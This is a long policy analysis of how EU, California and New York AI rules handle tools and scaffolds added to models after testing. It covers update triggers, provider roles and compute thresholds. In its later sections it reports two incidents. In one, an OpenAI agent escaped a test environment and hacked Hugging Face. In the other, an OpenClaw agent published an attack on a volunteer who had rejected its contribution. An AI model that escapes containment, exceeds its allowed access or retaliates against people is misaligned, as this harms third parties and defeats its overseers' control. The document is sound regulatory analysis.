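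A company that defined its trigger points by affordances and inference compute would retest its model when it connected a new tool or doubled the token limit. If it used only time and training compute, it could connect a command line and not retest until the next scheduled date. The Code's wording allows this because the six options are only examples, but it would be hard to justify for a product that gains new tools every few weeks.

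Even a well-chosen trigger point may lead to a weak test, because the lighter tests can be automated and the elicitation standard in Appendix 3 doesn't apply to them. If the company runs its usual set of questions without the new tool, the score will be the same as before and won't show how the tool changes what the model can do.

### Monitoring after release

A Signatory can track the tools it adds to a model more easily than the tools other people add. Measure 3.5 requires *post-market monitoring*, which means gathering information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects for as long as the model is on the market. A Signatory that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model in those products.

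Samwald and colleagues list eleven methods, including bug bounties, public leaderboards, analysis of usage logs, and searches of software repositories and forums for patterns of use. Searching repositories is probably the best way to find a new scaffold, because many developers publish their scaffolds there. A Signatory has to take the list into account but doesn't have to use any particular method on it.

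According to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained in July 2026 how analysing the use of deployed models can support monitoring and complement tests before release. It was speaking to the Signatory Taskforce, a group that the Signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. When people reach a model through the company's servers, the company can see from usage data, for example, that some customers have begun to run the model for hours at a time with dozens of tools. If people run downloaded weights on their own computers, the company has no logs to analyse and has to rely on repositories, forums, incident reports and outside research.

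Some of that research should come from independent evaluators. Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable model version on the market and to the version of that model with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can test the model with new scaffolds, including ones the company has not considered. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as its procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

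### When the Model Report needs an update

A Signatory must update its Model Report under Measure 7.6 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It doesn't need proof. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. A condition that the Signatory listed under Measure 7.2 has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
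3. The model's use or its integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the tests, materially improved the state of the art in testing, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The second example lists tools and inference compute alongside further training, so a Signatory can't argue that nothing has changed just because the weights are the same.

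But the main test is whether the justification still holds, so the safety margin matters again. If a new tool raises the model's success rate from 12% to 13%, against a limit of 20%, the justification probably still holds. If the tool raises the rate to 19%, the model is still under the limit, but there is almost no margin left for under-elicitation or failing safeguards, and the Signatory would struggle to defend its justification. A company that left a wide margin will need fewer updates. A company that tested its model with more tools than the first product had will also need fewer, because it can add those tools later without going beyond what it has assessed.

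It is much less clear what counts as "material" between these extremes, and the glossary doesn't define the word. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) criticises the Code and similar rules for relying on terms like this without saying when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. It proposes more specific triggers. A jump in benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, a marked change in refusals or a new dangerous capability would require a full re-evaluation. A change to a component such as tool access, the system prompt or the inference budget would only have to be logged within a fixed time, however small its effect.

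Such a log would help with tools, because many small additions can add up to a large one even if none looks material by itself. But the proposal doesn't settle what the threshold for re-evaluation should be, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could learn to stay below it on the chosen benchmarks.

Outsiders currently have little chance of noticing a missed update. Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine model providers disclose to the public. Eight kept public release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on offer was the one in the published safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, and the AI Office can demand much more.

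### How quickly the Signatory has to act

If a Signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the update and a full systemic risk assessment before it puts the change on the market. All of Appendix 3 applies to that assessment, including state-of-the-art elicitation, but the Signatory can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. For example, a company that connects a model to a command line might keep its description of likely attackers, but it would have to run the hacking tests again. It couldn't avoid this by calling the tool a change to the product, since the glossary counts the versions with and without the tool as one model.

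The AI Office doesn't have to approve the change, but under Measure 7.7 the Signatory sends it the updated report within five business days of confirming the update internally. The Signatory can delay this by up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report explaining why it accepted the risks. Customers may therefore be using the new tool for some time before the AI Office sees the full test results.

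The deadline for other changes is looser. Under Measure 7.6, the update "should" be complete "within a reasonable amount of time" after the Signatory becomes aware of the grounds for it. Because the time starts at that point, a company with poor monitoring gets longer to respond. Elsewhere the chapter sets exact deadlines. For example, a Signatory has two days to submit its first report after learning that a model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

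Measure 7.6 doesn't require a Signatory to stop selling the model while it works on the update, but Measure 4.2 may. If the Signatory concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

### The six-monthly update

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This update also requires a full assessment, though signatories can again reuse work that still applies. Elicitation must be state of the art at the time of the new assessment, so evaluators can't repeat an earlier test with an old scaffold if better ones have appeared. For the strongest models, these regular reassessments do more than any of the forecasting duties to bring later enhancements into the tests.

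A Signatory can skip the update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. The word "materially" is missing here, so even a minor new tool appears to rule out this exception.
- The Signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. The Code doesn't specify what happens if that release slips.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the Signatory has identified.

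A model also leaves the six-monthly cycle when the Signatory's newer models overtake it, though people may keep using it and building better software around it for years. The general duty to update its Model Report still applies, but the Signatory has to notice that something has changed.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A Signatory can use an exemption to release a "similarly safe or safer" model without external tests. The model is compared with another model, which Appendix 2 calls the *safe reference model*. The Signatory must know enough about the reference model's design and abilities, and the Code assumes that it does for its own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

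The Signatory makes the comparison separately for each risk. It must meet the conditions on benchmark scores and on known differences, such as those in affordances, and must also foresee no materially different way the risk could lead to harm.

The exemption also removes the duty to give external evaluators free access after release. If the exemption covers every risk, the six-monthly updates are no longer required either. The Signatory must still carry out its own assessment and respond if something undermines the result.

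The condition on affordances covers cases that the benchmarks could miss. Suppose a company has a reference model that works only in a chat window. It gives the same network a browser and a command line and sells the combination as an agent. For comparisons like this, the glossary treats each version as a separate model. The two versions may get identical scores on a benchmark of plain questions, because the questions don't require tools. But the company knows about the difference in tool access and can easily foresee that it makes hacking easier. The agent therefore doesn't qualify for the cyber risk, even if nobody has measured an increase. It might still qualify for another risk that the tools don't affect.

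A later discovery can also disqualify the reference model. If somebody publishes a scaffold that makes a reference model from before July 2025 good at hacking, there are reasonable grounds to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable. Any newer model that relied on comparison with it loses its basis for the exemption. The Signatory then has six months to find another reference model or do everything the exemption allowed it to skip.

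### Does an outsider's new scaffold count?

Suppose a programmer with no connection to the Signatory publishes a free scaffold for searching company networks. An existing model using the scaffold finds and exploits weaknesses that it missed in the Signatory's tests. The Signatory hasn't changed the weights, the interface or its own products. The scaffold could count as a change in the model's affordances, a change in its use or integrations, or neither.

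The European Commission's report on who manages risk inside a company interprets a different part of the chapter, but its method is useful here. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should have a practical effect).

The ordinary meaning of "affordances" could include or exclude the scaffold. Measure 7.6 mentions "access to additional tools" without specifying who provides it, which favours including the scaffold. But Appendix 1.3 describes affordances and related sources of risk in terms of the model's configuration, its properties and the context in which it is made available on the market, which are largely the provider's decisions. If the interface already allowed customers to connect any tool, the scaffold only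 made better use of the access the model had.

The surrounding text gives a stronger reason not to treat every scaffold as a change in affordances. A Signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's affordances "have not changed", and even an immaterial change rules out this exception. Programmers publish new scaffolds for popular models all the time, so if each one changed the model's affordances, the exception would almost never apply to a model that programmers can access. There is a stronger case for counting a scaffold as a change if it connects the model to something it could not reach before, such as laboratory equipment.

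"Use" fits more easily, because the glossary expressly includes use by other actors. A model that runs inside somebody's network-searching agent also has a new integration. The change still has to be material. A scaffold with ten thousand downloads would probably meet that test, while one that nobody has tried would not. A scaffold with a handful of users is harder to judge if one of them is a competent criminal group. Appendix 1.2 lists the ability of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm among the features of systemic risk, so the number of users alone would be a poor measure of materiality.

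The fifth example in Measure 7.6 applies regardless of how many people use the scaffold. If a freely available program draws much stronger abilities out of the model than the Signatory's own tests did, those tests no longer reliably show what the model can do in the real world. Under the Code's definition, elicitation aims to measure the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained", so the assessment may be materially inaccurate if the scaffold reveals an ability the original tests missed, even if nobody has used the scaffold for an attack.

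The chapter's purpose supports this result, because the danger to a company's network is the same whoever wrote the scaffold. Proportionality is a reason not to require a full assessment for every script on GitHub, but the word "materially" already prevents that.

On the best reading, the scaffold usually leaves the model's affordances unchanged but can still require an update, either because people have started to use it or because it shows that the tests were too weak. The Signatory would have a "reasonable amount of time" to respond because it didn't make the change. If it built the same scaffold into its own product and this undermined its justification, it would have to complete the full assessment before selling the new version.

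## Who is responsible in the EU when someone else adds the tools?

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that provide or use AI systems. A tool or scaffold usually counts as part of the system, but any dangerous ability it brings out lies in the model. When different companies supply the two parts, the one that adds the tools seldom has to test what the model can do with them, and the model's provider, which does have to test, may never learn about the tools.

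### Where the model ends and the system begins

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. It becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for AI systems normally both apply to an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient.

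Tools from third parties make the division harder to apply. Many agents accept *skills*, small packages of instructions and scripts that a user downloads and installs. A skill that explains how to scan a company's network is part of the system and doesn't change the model's weights, but the agent can follow it only if the model is capable enough. The Act partly recognises this dependence. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. The Code covers only models, but it requires Signatories to test them for the context in which they are expected to be used, including systems that other companies may build.

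A company that puts its own model into its own agent has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. If it supplies the model to another company that builds the agent, it remains the model provider and the other company becomes the system provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer who launches an agent in the EU also counts as the model provider if the developer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU. For a model with systemic risk, that customer would have to assess the model's dangers even though it didn't train or change the model.

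### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run counts as further development of the same model, whether before or after release. The Act does not specify when another company that modifies the model takes over the provider's duties. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that providers and their licensees deal with this uncertainty in their contracts.

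Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who can't find out or estimate that figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

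A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties in Article 55, including evaluation. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The one-third figure has not changed since July 2025, as far as the Commission's public pages show. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave it in April 2026, and in May 2026 the download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no newer version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same thresholds as the original, although it dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which could suggest a revision.

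### Why a scaffold doesn't reach the threshold

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute C of many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold for a modifier would be 10²⁵.

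Connecting this model to a command line doesn't change its parameters, so it uses no training compute, but developing a good scaffold requires test runs. Suppose a team makes 1,000 of them, each 50 million tokens long. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the test runs use about 2 × 10²² operations.

| Change to the model in the example | Operations | Share of original training compute |
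|---|---|---|
| Modification at the threshold | 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Fine-tuning at 1% of the original training | 3 × 10²³ | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on the scale of Toolformer | 3 × 10²² | 0.1% |
| 1,000 long test runs of a scaffold | 2 × 10²² | 0.07% |
| Connecting a tool | 0 | 0% |

The compute used in the test runs probably doesn't count. The guidelines exclude compute spent on evaluations and compute that improves a model only through what people learn. An engineer who reads the record of a failed run and then rewrites the scaffold is learning in this way.

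Even fine-tuning a model to use tools, as in Toolformer, would fall far short of the threshold. As a share of the original training compute, the threshold is more than 300 times what Toolformer's fine-tuning used. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

A builder who only adds tools to a model is very unlikely to become its provider. The guidelines treat modifying a model and integrating it into a system as separate acts, and their test for who made a modification may depend on who controls the weights. Under the Commission's FAQ, which is stricter, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The AI Office could still try to apply the general test to a scaffold, since the guidelines' one-third figure is only indicative, and UK AISI's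 example of a success rate rising from 5% to 30% certainly looks like a significant change in capabilities.

One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold applies poorly to tools. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is plausible for light fine-tuning. But the gain from a scaffold has little to do with training compute, and a scaffold that required no training may surprise the original provider more than fine-tuning that used a lot of compute.

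This may be changing. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that another AI Office FAQ links the shift in duties to operational control over the resulting system as well as to the level of modification. A company that hosts an agent has considerable operational control, even if it never changes the weights.

### What the original provider has to tell the builder

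Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the model's provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. It must be enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The Commission's FAQ lists the contents:

- the tasks the model is intended for and the policy on acceptable use;
- technical details, such as the architecture and the formats of inputs and outputs;
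- what integration requires, including instructions, infrastructure and necessary tools;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected it.

The provider has to offer this documentation without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk.

"Necessary tools" here means what a builder needs to connect the model. The list doesn't include test scores with a browser, the token budget used to get them or any part of the Model Report. A builder could argue that nobody can understand a model's capabilities without knowing that it becomes much better at hacking with a command line. That is a reasonable reading of the article's purpose, but a provider who supplied only the listed items would have a decent defence.

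Information also flows mainly from the model's provider to the company building the agent. That company has no general duty to tell the provider which tools it has connected, although a contract can require this.

### What the high-risk rules would add

The Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* AI systems, which are safety components in certain regulated products or are used in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. They must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements.

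Under these rules, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system becomes its provider, so adding a tool can shift responsibility. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists external tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile. An original provider who expects customers to connect tools can include those tools in the first assessment, which makes customers less likely to become providers by connecting them.

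A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general-purpose system to build a program that ranks job applicants from their CVs, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the company instead gives all its employees a general assistant, and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates, it is much less clear whether the company becomes a provider.

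The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would place more responsibility on the seller of the general assistant. If the assistant's documents and advertising present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the product's examples promote the banned use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On this reading, many makers of general agents would have the full set of duties before a customer installed any skills. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding.

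The makers of the tools have a smaller role. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies tools for it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. But it exempts third parties that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, as many skill developers do.

None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service on those dates will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. An agent launched in 2027 could therefore stay exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Act doesn't specify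 whether adding a tool counts as such a change.

The high-risk rules would in any case miss much of what safety evaluators test for. Using an agent to find weaknesses in a client's network by attacking it with permission is probably not on the list of high-risk uses, however capable the agent is.

### Do existing duties already reach agents?

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has argued that the Act covers agents, but not well enough. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presented the organisation's research shortly before it published its report, *Ahead of the Curve*. It describes agents as general-purpose models with added scaffolding. The Act's chapter on models applies to the underlying model, and the chapter on high-risk systems may apply to the whole agent, so model providers, system providers and *deployers* (those who use a system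 in their work) all have responsibilities. In the report, the organisation nevertheless asked the EU to clarify how the Act applies (Werner, 2025, *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*).

There is a strong argument that the Act already applies for a model with systemic risk. The provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes its use under the Commission's guidelines. This duty doesn't end when somebody else writes the scaffold. The Commission cites the Code's rule on matching the expected use context as one that deals with agents. A Signatory may also have to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6 because of a third party's tool.

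Other rules apply to the agent itself. Since August 2026, agents that deal with people have had to disclose that they are AI, and Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's guidelines, they should also disclose whom they are acting for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds data protection, cybersecurity and product liability law. These laws may help people harmed by an agent, but they don't require anyone to measure how much a new tool improves a model's ability to hack.

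Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), also of The Future Society, conclude in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They argue that only model providers have to address misuse, while agent providers have just general cybersecurity requirements. Model providers must consider "foreseeable" integrations, but the AI Office hasn't explained what that requires for agents.

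Gardhouse and Oueslati also describe an incident from February 2026 involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. After a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Contributors to such an agent may include the model's provider, the developers of the agent program, whoever wrote any skills it uses and the person who set it running. The Act largely exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or come under the transparency rules. Someone who writes a skill may not have made an AI system, and someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby isn't a deployer.

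| Who adds the tool | Usual role under the Act | Duty to assess the systemic risk again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a systemic-risk model, in its own agent | Provider of both model and system | Yes, as part of its continuous duty |
| A company that builds an agent on someone else's model | Provider of the system | No; the duty stays with the model's provider |
| The author of a free skill | Usually none | No |
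| A business that installs the skill | Deployer | No |
| A hobbyist who installs the skill | None | No |

Schnurr identifies a further gap, which arises if an agent with broad access to a company's systems begins to do something on the high-risk list without anyone having deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr considers the rule that shifts responsibility to whoever changes the intended purpose "not well-suited" to this case, because nobody deliberately changed the purpose.

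The critics are right that outsiders who add tools to a model mostly take on no duties by doing so. This leaves a small gap for a model on its provider's servers and a wider one for a model with downloadable weights, whose provider is still responsible but can do little about a new skill. The provider of a model below the systemic-risk threshold has no duty to assess systemic risk, even though tools can make up for a lot of training. With a compute-equivalent gain of 20, like Toolformer's, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The Commission could designate such a model as one with systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model.

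### Guidance on agents so far

The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". In its short answer on the subject, it refers to the relevant passages of the Code without interpreting them. The Commission also mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, so more detailed advice on testing may follow.

In May 2026 the Commission was also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. These should explain when a third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and Schnurr expects separate guidance on substantial modification. Uuk reports that in November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice.

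Schnurr describes the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Its criteria are whether a software update introduces new routes for an attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A company could use the same criteria to assess a new tool for an agent. They would cover the addition of a command line, which a threshold based on training compute misses, but someone would still have to run tests to find out whether the tool meets them.

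## What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk. Neither law specifies which tools a model should have in a test, how hard testers should try to bring out its abilities, or how much computing power they should allow. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went further, as did the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025.

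### Which risks and models California's law covers

SB 53 concerns only *catastrophic risk*. The text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will contribute materially to a very large harm. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

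- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item matters for testing because a model without tools can't carry out a cyberattack and can only write code or instructions for a person to use. Testing the bare model for this risk means testing a setup in which it can't occur. SB 53 doesn't say this explicitly, but its definition gives an evaluator a good argument for including a command line and a scaffold. The definition also appears to exclude attacks that a person directs step by step with a model's help, although the EU Code covers them.

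The count towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Connecting a tool adds nothing to the count. Even if developing a scaffold counted as a material modification, the 1,000 long test runs in the earlier example would come to only 0.02% of the threshold. Building an agent on somebody else's model does not make a company a frontier developer, because the term covers only those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power for training.

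Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before they begin to train or deploy a model. That makes a definition based on tools or inference compute unlikely, because nobody knows at that stage what scaffolds people will build.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. This includes letting programmers connect the model to their own programs and publishing its weights, but not giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model. Because catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment, a developer can't exclude a danger from its assessment just because a customer would supply the tools.

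SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's network with an ordinary attack program and use a model only to translate the ransom note. The exclusion would probably apply, because the program did the damage. But if the model chose the target, ran the program and changed tactics whenever an attack failed, it contributed materially, even though it needed the program to do so. A scaffold that contains most of the expertise and uses the model only to fill gaps would be a harder case.

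### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer, meaning one whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must write and publish a *frontier AI framework*. This document has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Those most relevant to testing are:

- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- reviewing its assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
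- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- managing risks from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

The ten subjects do not include elicitation, tool access, scaffolding or inference compute. A good description of how a company assesses its thresholds would cover its test conditions, but "approaches" is a weak requirement. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it runs evaluations appropriate to each risk. It could also describe an approach to third-party assessment in which it seldom uses third parties.

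Another of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so outside guidance may influence the framework. If testers broadly agree that a hacking test needs a command line and a large token budget, a framework that ignores this is harder to defend. The developer still decides how far to follow such practices, because it is only required to describe how it incorporates them.

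Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a *transparency report* by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report contains basic information such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card, the long document many developers publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all the required information.

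Unlike an EU Model Report, the summaries don't have to include the test conditions. A California report could accurately state that a model failed every hacking task without mentioning that it ran out of tokens on half of them.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover agents that have more tools and fewer restrictions than anything the developers sell. SB 53 doesn't prescribe tests for those agents either.

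### When a changed model needs a new report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require a new report, so each large developer sets its own threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also publish these reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to define a threshold.

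It is unclear whether adding a tool can count as a substantial modification. SB 53 defines an AI model as a "machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy", and a model with a command line can do more by itself than the same model in a chat window. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, which include alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems.

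The definition of "deploy", however, lists "modification" and "combination with other software" separately, which suggests that connecting a model to a tool doesn't modify the model. SB 1047 expressly treated access to tools as a modification, but SB 53 doesn't repeat that definition. These arguments seem stronger, so a developer that left tools out of its trigger would probably comply with the law. A developer that chose to include them would have to keep to that choice.

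A developer doesn't need to write a new report when an outsider publishes a scaffold for its model, however much the scaffold improves the model, because the duty arises when the developer itself deploys a version. Under the EU Code, the same scaffold could require an updated Model Report.

A substantial modification requires a new test only if the large developer has promised in its framework to test substantially modified models. The developer's new report has to summarise the assessments it carried out under that framework. If the framework allows it to rely on results from the model's previous version, the report can summarise those.

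### How a published promise becomes binding

The law binds developers mainly by requiring them to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises to run its hacking tests with a command line and at least 50 million tokens per task. If it then tests a new model in a chat window to meet a launch date, it has broken the law. A violation would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate" elicitation. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises, although competitors, customers and researchers can read the frameworks and may think less of a vague one.

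A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework, which it may do at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, a company that finds its 50-million-token tests too expensive can reduce the token budget if it publicly explains the change.

SB 53 also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, this also covers statements about how they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

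This could matter for under-elicitation. Suppose a developer states that its model can't break into a company's network, but tested it only without tools. California's attorney general could argue that the statement is misleading because a reader would assume the test included the tools an attacker would use. The developer could reply that it honestly believed the result. That defence would be much weaker if the developer's engineers had already seen the success rate rise from 5% to 30% with more tokens, as in UK AISI's example.

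Outsiders would rarely know what the engineers had seen, so SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers them if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, or if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

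The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Details of an effective hacking scaffold could plausibly fall under all four grounds. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Penalties and the case against OpenAI

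Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3%. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but its penalty clause doesn't cover them.

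California's best-known action against a frontier developer in 2026 appears to rest on other laws. In July, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

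California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the Hugging Face hack.

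Boone mentions no claim under SB 53. One reason may be that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while SB 53 provides only for the capped penalty. SB 53 leaves other legal duties intact, so the state can use it alongside other laws.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the hack. Developers have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, but most of the definition covers only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. An incident without such harm counts only if the model used deceptive techniques to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

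The hack also complicates the case for stronger elicitation. Testers need to give an agent realistic tools to find out what it can do, but the agent may be able to use those tools to harm somebody outside the test. If a rule required better tools in tests, the tests would also need better isolation.

### What SB 1047 would have required

In August 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill defined a *post-training modification* as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning, "providing the model with access to tools or data", removing safeguards, or combining the model with other software.

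Before starting to train a large model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol that described in detail "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". A developer could hardly have met this requirement by testing only the bare model.

In its testing procedure, the developer also had to take reasonable care to evaluate *covered model derivatives*, which included copies of the model combined with other software. Some of the bill's duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled, but this one had no such limit, so on its face it extended to agents built by outsiders.

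An earlier draft of the bill was more exact about whose skill testers should consider. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after third-party experts fine-tuned and otherwise modified the model. A developer couldn't have cleared a model by showing that ordinary users couldn't get dangerous results from it. The final bill dropped this definition and relied on "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" instead.

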